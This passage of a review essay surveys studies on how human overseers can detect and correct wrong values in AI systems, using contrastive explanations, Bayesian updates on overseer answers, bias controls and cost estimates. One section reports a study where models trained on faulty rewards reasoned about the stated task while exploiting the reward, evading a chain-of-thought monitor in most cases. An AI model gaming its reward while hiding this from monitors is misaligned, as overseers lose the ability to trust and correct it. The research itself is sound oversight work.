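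Designers looking for wrong values could instead add up how strongly each agent prefers its own final position to the other's. In the first case this gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. In the second it gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, because the driver that crashed would also rather be in the other position. Nobody seems to have tested this score with people.

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, take a related approach. They collect disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir but keep only those that pass three tests:

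- Both policies are confident in their choice. Softmax, a formula that turns the values of the available actions into shares adding up to 1, gives each policy's preferred action a share. The average of the two shares must exceed 0.8.
- Both policies rate the starting situation about equally, with a difference below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- After ten steps, each policy rates its own final situation about as highly as the other policy rates its own, again with a difference below 0.1.

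The fast and cautious drivers could pass the last test because each is satisfied with where it ended up, but the driver that crashed would fail it.

Gajcin and colleagues tried the tests on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane next to another car. They trained a cautious policy that slows down and merges behind the other car, then compared it with policies whose reward gave increasing weight to making progress.

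| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious policy | Disagreements that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The policy with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other car, while the rest sped up and merged in front, so the counts match what the cars did. Two fully trained policies with the same reward function still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times, and none of those disagreements passed the tests. The same was true when one policy had received only a tenth of the training. An overseer who watched unfiltered disagreements could spend hours on differences that have nothing to do with values.

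The tests have weaknesses. Gajcin and colleagues point out that the results depend on the chosen thresholds. The confidence test also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward makes a policy look more confident without changing what it does. A policy with both wrong values and poor skill may fail the tests, and the overseer would then never see its wrong values.

The final output isn't easy to use either. In one example, the output is that one policy prefers situations with smaller x and y (the car's position), h (heading) and v (speed), and larger u (steering angle). Gajcin and colleagues did not test it on people. Designers may not need the filter when a single planner generates every behavior, as with posterior samples, because the planner's skill is the same for each hypothesis. They are more likely to need it for separately trained networks.

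### Predicting what an agent will do

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports that contrasts did not help participants predict the next move of an agent, Bob, in a maze. A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave Bob's move in every situation. A contrastive explanation gave Bob's move only where it differed from that of another player, Alice, and otherwise referred the reader to Alice's policy. Participants had already memorized that policy, which was to move up if the vertical position was below 10, otherwise move down, and stay put if the way was blocked.

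Each tree was either small, with four or five end points, or large, with nine or ten. People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large, and found the questions easier with it when both were small. When the complete tree was smaller than the contrastive one, people answered faster with it and found the questions easier. When the contrastive tree was smaller, it had no significant advantage in speed or difficulty. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and didn't differ significantly in any comparison.

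This is compatible with the result for delivery routes because the tasks differ. Predicting Bob's move requires knowing what Bob does, and Alice's policy is useful only as a shorthand. But people can't tell whether a route is the best one without knowing what else the robot could have done. Narayanan and colleagues' participants also had to remember Alice's policy, whereas an overseer looking at a map can see both routes. The study excluded 36 of its 87 recruits for repeatedly failing practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees.

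People can also learn to predict an agent's actions without learning what it values. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) tested explanations that show an agent's current situation next to a similar one in which it would act differently. For example, an agent in a small grid has to shoot a dragon, and walls and trees may block its line of fire. The explanation might show where the agent would have to stand before it would shoot. The RACCER program searches possible sequences of actions for a situation that takes few steps to reach, is likely under the agent's own policy, and reliably leads to the other action.

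After attention checks, 63 people saw explanations from RACCER, and 58 saw explanations from an older program that generates altered situations without checking whether the agent could reach them. Both groups studied two agents, one after the other. One agent took longer routes to keep costs down, while the other chopped through walls to finish quickly. The RACCER group predicted the agents' actions correctly 76.19% of the time and the other group 70.94%, a statistically significant difference.

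Both groups then chose which agent they would use to save money and which to save time. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, which is not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. People could therefore predict most of an agent's moves and still do little better than chance at identifying which of two simple goals it served. The study never showed them the two agents facing the same wall side by side, which might have made the difference obvious.

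*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) found that summaries and answers to "why not" questions helped people answer questions about teams of agents. This again tested whether people knew what the agents do, not whether they could judge if the agents should do it.

### Telling people where to look

Sometimes people know what they want but can't tell what a robot has misunderstood. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. Participants knew all four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and from people. The robot had learned only three of these well, and participants gave it new demonstrations by guiding its arm.

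Before the new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, carried out the task according to its learned reward function, or named the objective it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues then measured how much the demonstrations improved the learned reward function, on a scale where 1 is the full range of quality among the test trajectories.

| What the robot did first | Average change in quality |
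|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behavior | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain objective | +0.021 |

People who watched the robot did no better than people who got no guidance. They often misidentified the problem and worked on the wrong objective. Any design that relies on an overseer to diagnose a fault from a single behavior could have the same problem.

The improvement in the last row depends on how the program used the demonstrations. After the robot named an objective, the program treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that objective. When it weighted all objectives equally, the result was −0.017, no better than the other conditions. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the program what people are attending to. The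 robot also always named the right objective in this study, which a real system could not guarantee.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), comes closer to a contrast because the robot shows two trajectories and asks which is better. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, assumes nothing about poorly taught ones, and treats features that a language model labels irrelevant as probably unimportant. When it then searches for pairs with high information gain, it tends to find ones that differ on the poorly taught features. It also names those features and asks the person to focus on them. In a user study, choosing pairs this way and asking people to focus on the named features each significantly improved the learned reward function, and each worked better when combined with the other.

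Focusing attention this way has a drawback, because the program assumes that the person ignores every feature it did not name. Suppose the parcel robot asks about routes P and Q in building B and tells the overseer to focus on privacy. An overseer who follows the instruction literally will choose Q if privacy matters at all. The answer no longer shows whether avoiding a room is worth more than 1.5 minutes, which was the reason to ask about those two routes. If the overseer instead rejects a route because of a danger that the robot didn't mention, the program will misread the objection as a statement about privacy.

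The instruction therefore suits cases where designers already know of a gap in what the robot has learned. To find faults they haven't thought of, designers should ask people for their judgment before naming the uncertain feature.

### Designing the display

The experiments suggest showing an overseer both behaviors in full, along with the consequences on which they differ. In Narayanan and colleagues' maze, a shorter description saved no time when it referred to something the overseer had to remember. One to three alternatives were enough to produce the large effect on judgments of delivery routes, though nobody compared that number with a longer list.

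Designers also have to decide who picks the alternative. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, let the user do it by asking a question such as why the agent went up instead of right. Let Q_t(s, a) be the value that the agent assigns to action a in situation s. The program builds an alternative policy from

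Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a),

where Q_I adds a bonus for the actions the user asked about. The bonus is large enough to change the agent's choice nearby but fades with distance d from the current situation, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²), so the agent gradually returns to its usual policy. The program simulates both policies and describes the outcomes that occur under one but not the other, in words such as "trap" or "forest" instead of coordinates.

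In a pilot survey, 82 people compared example explanations. They tended to prefer those that covered a whole policy rather than a single action and those that gave plenty of information. Participants said which explanations they found most helpful, but no one tested whether they understood the agent better.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a reason to let users choose. The study covered a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each, and analyzed answers from 104 people. Some saw a full explanation of each action, some saw a contrastive explanation of why the system chose it over one particular alternative, and some saw no explanation. People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation compared flipping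 a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't considered tossing it, so they weren't wondering why the robot chose one over the other.

This rule can't be absolute for oversight. An overseer who already has route Q in mind can ask about it, but the most valuable contrast may be one the overseer would never have requested. A display could answer the overseer's question first and then add the alternatives the program found, with enough detail to show why each is a realistic choice.

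The wording of the question also matters. People asked which of two clips is better may choose the one that most improves the robot's prospects or the one with the fewest mistakes. The program that learns from their answers has to assume one meaning of "better". *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested questions worded to match the program's assumption. Emphasizing improved prospects led to near-optimal behavior more often, but emphasizing mistakes did not help consistently. Designers should test the exact question with people before relying on the answers.

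A visual display may not always be necessary. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to choose the reward function that would lead to a better policy. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw a score for how well each one matched a person's preferences, and 95% when they saw both the score and a visual display. The small difference between 93% and 95% is not evidence that the display improved their choices. But the score requires preferences to compare with, so it can't replace a side-by-side contrast when designers are trying to learn those preferences.

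Designers should test a display by how often people make the right judgment, not by whether they like or trust it. In Winikoff's study, contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both systems. The median ratings out of 5 were 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation.

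More trust was appropriate in that study because its systems were trustworthy. A display that raised trust in a system with the wrong values would be harmful, and researchers can't detect that harm by testing only well-behaved systems. Sukkerd and colleagues' design is better because half of its robots had the wrong priorities. People's preferences are an equally poor guide to whether a display helps. Of the 12 people who taught the robot arm, five preferred to watch its current behavior and five preferred the explanation, even though watching didn't improve their teaching.

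### Judging a language model by one's own values

The strongest evidence for contrasts is that they help overseers with clear priorities judge whether a plan is the best available one. Contrasts also helped people pick the more skillful of two agents. It is less certain that they help people identify an agent's priorities, because the results of the highway experiment depended heavily on which clips people saw.

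In all of these accuracy tests, the experimenters supplied the right answer through a price list, a game score or the agents' training. The robotics experts in He and Dragan's study used their own judgment but never saw rival behaviors side by side. None of the studies tested whether people can spot wrong values in a current language model by comparing its behavior under rival hypotheses and judging by their own values.

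The result for delivery routes may not carry over unchanged to written answers. Differences between routes are easy to see on a map, but two answers may differ only in emphasis, which people may hardly notice, as in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test. A side effect of steering, such as a more thorough answer, may sway them instead. The comparison could also change the values people judge by, since *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities.

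A fair test could begin with people who have already decided a set of difficult cases on their own. Researchers would fine-tune some models on values that match those decisions and others on values that conflict with them. One group of participants would approve or reject each model's answers one at a time, and another would judge them next to rival models' answers. The researchers would need to count how often each group caught a conflicting model and how often it wrongly rejected a matching one. They could also ask participants to judge the same cases again some weeks later, because a person whose decisions change can't provide a reliable standard for the model.

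## Turning the overseer's answer into a correction

After an overseer picks one of the behaviors, designers have to decide how much to trust the answer. If an overseer who never errs picks route Q in building B, the probability of H2 rises from 0.3 to 1, because P is the better route under both H1 and H3. If the overseer picks the wrong route 20% of the time, the same answer is weaker evidence for H2.

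| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the answer Q | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| H2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| H3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.38. The expected information from the question also falls, from 0.88 to 0.24 bits. The designers have 0.96 bits of uncertainty about the overseer's answer, but 0.72 bits of that come from the overseer's errors and provide no information about values.

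If the overseer sees the same contrast again and picks Q again, the probability of H2 rises to 0.87, provided the overseer's errors are independent. If the second answer is P, the two answers cancel out and the probability returns to 0.3.

### Errors on close calls

A fixed error rate is a simplification, since people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The formula used earlier for the couriers allows for this. For a contrast, its sum runs over the *choice set* C, the options the person could have picked. In building B, P is better by 3 under H1 and H3, so a 20% error rate there implies a β of about 0.46. Under H2, Q is better by 5. The same β then implies an error rate of only 9%, and the answer Q raises the probability of H2 to 0.66, instead of 0.63 with the fixed rate.

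The model can underestimate the chance of a mistaken answer when the stakes are high. In building E, P scores 22 worse than Q under H3, so the formula puts the chance that an overseer who wants H3 would pick P at less than 1 in 10,000. One careless click on P would then nearly eliminate H3. Designers can avoid this by adding a minimum error rate of a few percent, which lets later answers restore H3.

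### When the program misunderstands the choice

The formula also depends on knowing what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

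They simulated mistakes of this kind in small grid worlds, with 24 cases of each. The table shows how much worse a robot did, on average, than one that knew the real choice set. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Could the person pick the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
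| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some extra | 2.06 |

The median was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. Swapping the real and assumed choice sets turns the mistake in the first row into the one in the second. Freedman and colleagues prove that these two mistakes cancel out on average if the person would pick the same option from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

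In the worst row, regret reached 24.7 in one case. This can happen when the person's pick is the worst of the options the robot assumed, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose people want H3 and an overseer is judging routes in building C. The clip of R fails to load, so the overseer compares P with Q and picks P, because P costs 15 and Q costs 18. If the program wrongly records a choice between P and R, it will conclude that the overseer rejected the safer route and eliminate H3. With the right choice set, it would have eliminated H2 and kept H3.

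This problem affects contrasts less than demonstrations, because the program decides what to show. The program should still record which clips the overseer watched to the end and leave the others out of the choice set C. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large choice set when in doubt, but the peanut example shows that this can mislead a robot when the person never noticed the best option.

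### Allowing "none of these"

An update can only favor hypotheses on the list, so it is misleading when the overseer has an objection that the list doesn't cover. Suppose the overseer dislikes both routes in building B because the robot is noisy and disturbs people at their desks. Forced to choose, the overseer picks P, where the noise ends sooner. With a 20% error rate, the program lowers the probability of H2 from 0.30 to 0.10, although the overseer's choice had nothing to do with privacy.

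Designers can make room for such objections by adding a placeholder hypothesis, "something else", with a probability of 0.1, and letting the overseer answer "none of these". Suppose overseers give that answer 5% of the time when their values are on the list and 50% of the time when they aren't. A single "none of these" then raises the placeholder's probability to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045) ≈ 0.53 and leaves the odds among H1, H2 and H3 unchanged.

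Some robots have to detect a missing hypothesis without being told. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot learned less from a person's correction when its hypotheses explained the correction poorly. This significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections and preserved performance when the corrections were relevant. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the idea to demonstrations. It also proposes switching to a richer set of hypotheses when confidence in all the current ones is very low, which requires more data and computation.

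This kind of detection can fail when a wrong hypothesis explains the person's behavior fairly well and the rest looks like noise. The 2020 method also can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people act. An explicit "none of these" answer is clearer evidence of a missing hypothesis, as long as the overseer has separate buttons for "these are equally good" and "I can't tell".

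The answer should then lead to new candidates:

1. The overseer explains the objection or sketches a better route.
2. The designers turn this into new hypotheses, such as a penalty for noise, both alone and combined with the penalties in H2 and H3.
3. They check the new hypotheses against earlier answers and divide most of the placeholder's probability among those that fit, keeping some back for further surprises.
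4. They look for a situation that distinguishes the new candidates.

Until that is done, the robot should be cautious. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it return to a safe default whenever a person makes a choice it had considered impossible.

### Asking what people expected

Sometimes designers know what they want but are mistaken about the robot or its surroundings. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who mixes up the switches will write a reward function that leads to the unsafe state, and one that leads to the safe state would look wrong to them. There may therefore be no reward function that a person would accept and that produces the behavior they want.

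The person's expectations are still a good guide. Mechergui and Sreedharan represent an expectation as a set of situations and a limit on how often the robot should be in them, such as never. Their program starts from the reward function the person wrote and a model of the person's beliefs about the environment.

1. It works out which plans would be best if those beliefs were true.
2. It lists situations that none of these plans reaches, which the person may want to avoid, and situations that all of them reach, which the person may want the robot to visit.
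3. It searches the real environment for a plan that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second.
4. If there is no such plan, it asks about the situations that stand in the way, with questions such as "do I need to avoid s?", and searches again.

Suppose the parcel robot's designers wrote H1 while looking at an old floor plan on which route P crosses no private rooms. The program might ask whether the robot has to avoid the two rooms that P now crosses. The designers could answer yes without working out what was wrong with their reward function.

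In five kinds of simulated grid task, the program needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task and grid size, and always took less than five minutes. Its plans are guaranteed to meet every expectation. A modified version of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but it was a weak baseline because it skipped the step that infers a posterior over reward functions and couldn't ask questions.

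The answers in these tests came from the true list of expectations, and the program already knew what the simulated person believed. Real people may find it hard to say whether a robot must avoid a particular square. Contrasting the two routes on an accurate map can make the question easier, because overseers then don't have to rely on their own beliefs about the building.

### Editing the program's conclusions in words

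A choice between two behaviors often doesn't show why the person made it. The couriers who avoided route P because of the cleaners seemed to care about privacy, and they had no way to correct that impression. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people see and edit what a program infers from each choice.

The method first finds a short list of considerations that matter in a given domain. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into about ten named dimensions, such as privacy or tradition for moral dilemmas. It also labels which option in a pair scores higher on each dimension. A text-embedding model represents each option as 4,096 numbers, and the method uses the labels to find the direction in this space that corresponds to each dimension.

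After each choice, the program shows three inferences in words, and the person corrects them. It then finds the weights θ on the dimensions that minimize

prediction error on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ holds the weights implied by the person's edits. The second term keeps the weights small, and μ sets how strongly the edits count.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on movies. Each person made 20 choices. Some only made choices, some also affirmed or removed each inference, and others also adjusted it on a five-level scale. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to accuracy in predicting choices left out of the fit.

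| Information used | Compared with | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, with named dimensions | Choices, with random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Choices and affirmed or removed inferences | Choices, with named dimensions | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choices and adjusted inferences | Choices, with named dimensions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant, but the small loss was not. Edits helped most after only a few choices. This suits contrasts, because an overseer can judge only a limited number of them. The best settings for λ and μ differed between the two domains, so a new domain would need a pilot study.

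People preferred the edited profiles in every condition, including the one on movies in which affirming and removing inferences didn't improve predictions. So an overseer's approval of a written summary is weak evidence that the summary is right.

People can also accept a false account of their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain why. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and some justified their supposed choice with details from the rejected response. The page showed only the rejected response, so a program that asks overseers for reasons should keep both behaviors on the screen and mark the chosen one.

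The named dimensions also limit what the overseer can correct. If noise isn't among them, the overseer can remove a false statement about privacy but can't say that the real objection is noise. A free-text box would let the overseer add a missing consideration, much as "none of these" does.

### Describing a reward from outputs

Overseers could also correct a reward function more easily if they had a plain description of what it favors. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) gives a way to generate such a description without knowing the intended reward.

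1. They save a model's answers to 50 fixed requests every 10 training steps, along with the reward for each answer.
2. They select the five requests whose answers varied most in reward.
3. A language model compares these answers and proposes eight descriptions of the reward.
4. They put each description into the prompt of a model that hasn't had this training, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.

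They tested this with three deliberately wrong rewards. One favored answers that exceeded a word limit, another favored Gemini's responses over equally good ones from Claude, and the third favored code that passed some tests but failed others. The descriptions they report identified these faults plainly. For example, the description of the second reward was that it favors the response written by Gemini, regardless of quality.

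Yan and Hewitt designed the experiment to improve *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a second model reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer and looks for signs of cheating. After ordinary training on the wrong rewards, the models usually reasoned about the stated task but gave answers that exploited the reward, and the monitor caught only 18% of these cases. Yan and Hewitt then trained new models with the description in half of the prompts. The monitor caught 85% of cases in these models, but it also wrongly flagged more models trained on the right reward, particularly on the task of comparing Gemini and Claude.

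The description made the fault easier to see but did not correct it, and the average rate of exploiting the reward fell only from 87% to 79%. The study also did not show people the descriptions. A sensible next step would be to show an overseer the description beside a high-reward and a low-reward answer, and change the reward if the overseer objects.

A description of the reward may also miss what the model has learned. For example, Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct.

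### Whether the comparison changes the judge

Bayesian updating treats the overseer's values as fixed during questioning. *Deflecting the Value Compass* gives a reason to doubt this, at least when people talk with a language model. Its experiment assigned 200 US adults to four groups of 50. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma that set personal interests against social ones, wrote advice, and completed a values questionnaire on a 1-to-6 scale.

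Before giving advice in the second round, three groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models were prompted not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma. No group used AI in the first or third round.

Compared with the readers, people who had a conversation moved 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) toward personal interests. Most of the change was in how much they valued achievement and power. By the third round, the differences from the readers were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Participants' ratings of the models did not predict who had shifted.

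An overseer who compares two routes or two written answers is more like the readers than like the people who had a conversation. The readers' priorities moved about a third as far as the conversation group's, and in a different direction. Every group saw AI text, so the study can't show whether reading it caused the readers' shift. The conversations also took longer, which may explain part of their effect. The experiment is a reason not to have a chatbot discuss the options with the overseer first, but it doesn't show that contrasts change people's values.

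Even a shift that fades by the next task can matter if the overseer answers while it lasts. The paper suggests measuring people's values before they talk with a model, asking them outside the conversation, or asking again later. Designers could use the same methods for a few contrasts and give more weight to answers that overseers reached on their own.

### Hidden labels, random order and repeated questions

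An overseer who sees "privacy first" above one answer may judge the label instead of the behavior. Haverals and Martin (2025) measured a similar effect with authorship labels in *The human-authorship halo*. They asked 556 people to compare pairs of passages, one by the writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and choose which better matched a given style.

| Labels | People chose the AI passage | AI judges chose the AI passage |
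|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and those of 13 AI models by 34.3 points, so hiding the labels would matter more with AI judges. People may object to missing labels, though. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), participants strongly disliked comments with no stated source, although labels also influenced how they judged the reasoning. Designers can hide the labels until the overseer has answered, then reveal them.

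Position can also affect a choice without the person knowing. Wu cites an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. AI judges have a similar bias, but toward the first option. When *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed them each pair of responses in both orders, they chose the first response both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%.

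Randomizing the order averages out position effects over many questions, but it doesn't correct any one answer. For an important contrast, the program should ask twice, swapping the sides the second time. An overseer who always picks the right-hand side will then choose P once and Q once, and the two answers will cancel.

Repeating a question also shows how reliable the overseer is. If errors are independent and occur at rate e, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 32% when e is 20% and 18% when e is 10%. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. They varied the layout so people wouldn't recognize the repeated cases. On average, 6 to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated case differed from that person's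 usual answer, and the rate was higher for cases with more trade-offs.

An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), questioned each person in up to ten sessions. In its larger experiment, with 82 people, answers varied 12 to 14% of the time on controversial cases but at most 1% on uncontroversial ones. Designers should therefore estimate an overseer's error rate from questions about as hard as the contrasts they plan to show.

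Mistakes on the hard cases can also do the most damage. Wu trained reward models on data in which 30% of the preferences were reversed. Reversing the clearest preferences left most of what the models learned intact, but reversing the closest ones left almost none of it.

Repeating a question won't reveal an error that the overseer makes every time. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer considerations over the sessions, while others seemed to vary at random. Fatigue could explain either pattern, but a person may also have thought the question through and changed their mind, so a different answer isn't always an error. If an overseer's answers move steadily in one direction, designers should show the overseer the earlier and later answers together and ask which one stands, instead of averaging them.

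## What the checking costs and what it leaves out

Repeating a question takes more of an overseer's time, and each extra candidate or building takes more computing. The added time and computing make the overseer more likely to see a contrast that reveals the fault. But some faults stay hidden however many candidates the designers compare.

### How many samples to draw

If a hypothesis has probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 2%. Its last column shows how long an overseer would need to judge every pair of samples at 1.92 minutes per pair, the median time for a comparison in *JudgmentBench* (2026).

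| Samples | Chance of missing the hypothesis | Possible pairs | Time to judge every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 45 | 1.4 hours |
| 50 | 36% | 1,225 | 39 hours |
| 150 | 5% | 11,175 | 358 hours |

Grouping the samples by route removes most of the work for an overseer, who would otherwise have 11,175 pairs to judge. The program has to plan a route for every sample before it can group them, so extra samples mostly add computation.

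The percentages assume independent samples. Neighboring samples in a Markov chain tend to be alike, and a particle filter duplicates some of its samples. If 150 such samples are only as informative as 50 independent ones, the chance of missing the hypothesis is 36% instead of 5%. The calculation also assumes the posterior is accurate. If a poor model of human choice lowers the hypothesis's probability from 2% to 0.02%, even 150 independent samples will miss it 97% of the time.

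### A plan for every sample in every situation

He and Dragan's program proposes a new environment by planning for each of 500 sampled reward functions in each of 64 candidate environments, which makes 32,000 plans. This took 4 minutes on a Google Cloud machine because the program could compute 500 plans at once, at a rate of about 158 per second. Computing them one at a time, at 2.57 per second, would have taken about three and a half hours.

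Computing in batches was possible because the simulated car followed simple equations, and each plan covered only 10 time steps. For harder tasks, the behavior may have to come from reinforcement learning. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, note that training can take several hours or days for a task with visual input. At three hours each, 32,000 training runs would take one machine about 11 years.

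Designers also have to divide the work between samples and environments. Suppose they want to catch a hypothesis that has a probability of 2% and stands out in only one environment in 200. With 500 samples and 64 random environments, which makes 32,000 plans, the samples will almost certainly include the hypothesis, but the chance that any of the environments reveals it is only 27%. With 100 samples and 320 environments, which makes the same number of plans, the chance that the samples include the hypothesis and at least one environment reveals it is 69%. But fewer samples give rougher estimates of information gain.

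### Three ways of producing candidates

A method that makes new candidates cheaply may still need a lot of computing to turn them into behavior.

| Method | Cost of one more candidate | Cost of showing its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a posterior | Almost nothing, once the sampler is running | A new plan or training run |
| Training separate models | A training run | Running the model, or further training if it only scores behavior |
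| Steering one model | Preparing and testing an instruction or a vector | Running the model |

Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 reward functions from a posterior in five minutes on a laptop, using rankings of recorded games as evidence. They first trained a network to describe each game screen with a short list of features, then added up those features for each recording. Checking a new set of weights on these features therefore takes a few multiplications and no planning. To show an overseer what an agent would do under one of the 100,000 functions, the designers would still have to train an agent on it.

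If each candidate is a separate model, the designers have to repeat the training for each one in advance and then load every model at once, as *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) points out. Using adapters on a shared network reduces memory use more than training time. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), an ensemble of 16 image classifiers with a shared network had about 14 times fewer parameters than 16 separate ones and needed 9 times less memory to run, but took about as long to train. *Soft Specialists* (2026) describes the same memory saving for language models.

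Extra ensemble members may also add little. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained 261 adapted models to predict brain activity and found that a well-chosen 15 did almost as well together as all 261. The useful variety came mainly from differences in architecture. Changing the random seed or the subset of training data contributed little, so enlarging an ensemble that way may only add near-duplicates.

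Steering usually takes less work to set up. According to *Steerable by Design* (2026), a standard steering vector requires 144 generated examples per concept. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that preparation takes about 15 minutes with 1,000 pairs of texts.

Finding a layer and a strength that work takes longer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 concepts on three models. Each trial generated 100 answers and had another model score them, which took about four and a half minutes for a model with 27 billion parameters. On average, a search needed 13.7 trials to come within 5% of its best result, or about an hour at that speed. Searching only the 15 layers where the text pairs gave the most consistent directions cut this to 8.2 trials, but noticeably worsened the result for 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model. Designers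 can't tell during a search whether the best result has already come up, so careful ones might run all 50 budgeted trials, which would take nearly four hours per value.

After that, steering adds very little computation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found no measurable delay in a 70-billion-parameter model answering one request at a time. For a medical image model, *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) reports that the whole steering process takes about 27 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with several days of reinforcement learning per model.

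Steering saves compute only in making the candidate. Reproducing the steering experiments in *IDEEA* (2026) takes about 1,200 GPU-hours, most of them spent generating answers for the tests. Testing a fine-tuned model would require generating just as many answers. Designers who want to try each candidate on thousands of requests will therefore save less by steering than the difference in setup compute suggests.

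### The overseer's minutes

The time a person spends checking depends mainly on the number and length of the contrasts, whichever method produced the candidates. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people as they judged AI responses and then explained their reasoning aloud. *JudgmentBench* timed both comparisons and scoring against a detailed rubric. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people ranked two long answers to a difficult question. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), people chose between answers about long videos after an AI model had found the relevant moments.

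| Task | Time per item |
|---|---|
| Judging AI responses | Just under 1 minute |
| The same, with reasons spoken aloud | About 6 minutes |
| Comparing two outputs | 1.9 minutes |
| Scoring with a rubric | 4.7 minutes |
| Ranking two long answers | 7 minutes |
| The same, while marking good and bad passages | 7.6 minutes |
| Choosing between answers about long videos | 7 to 11 minutes |

An hour therefore covers about 31 ordinary comparisons but only eight or nine pairs of long answers. Asking for reasons made the short judgments take about six times as long. For long answers, marking passages added only 9% to the time, probably because people had to read closely anyway, so asking for reasons is more worthwhile there.

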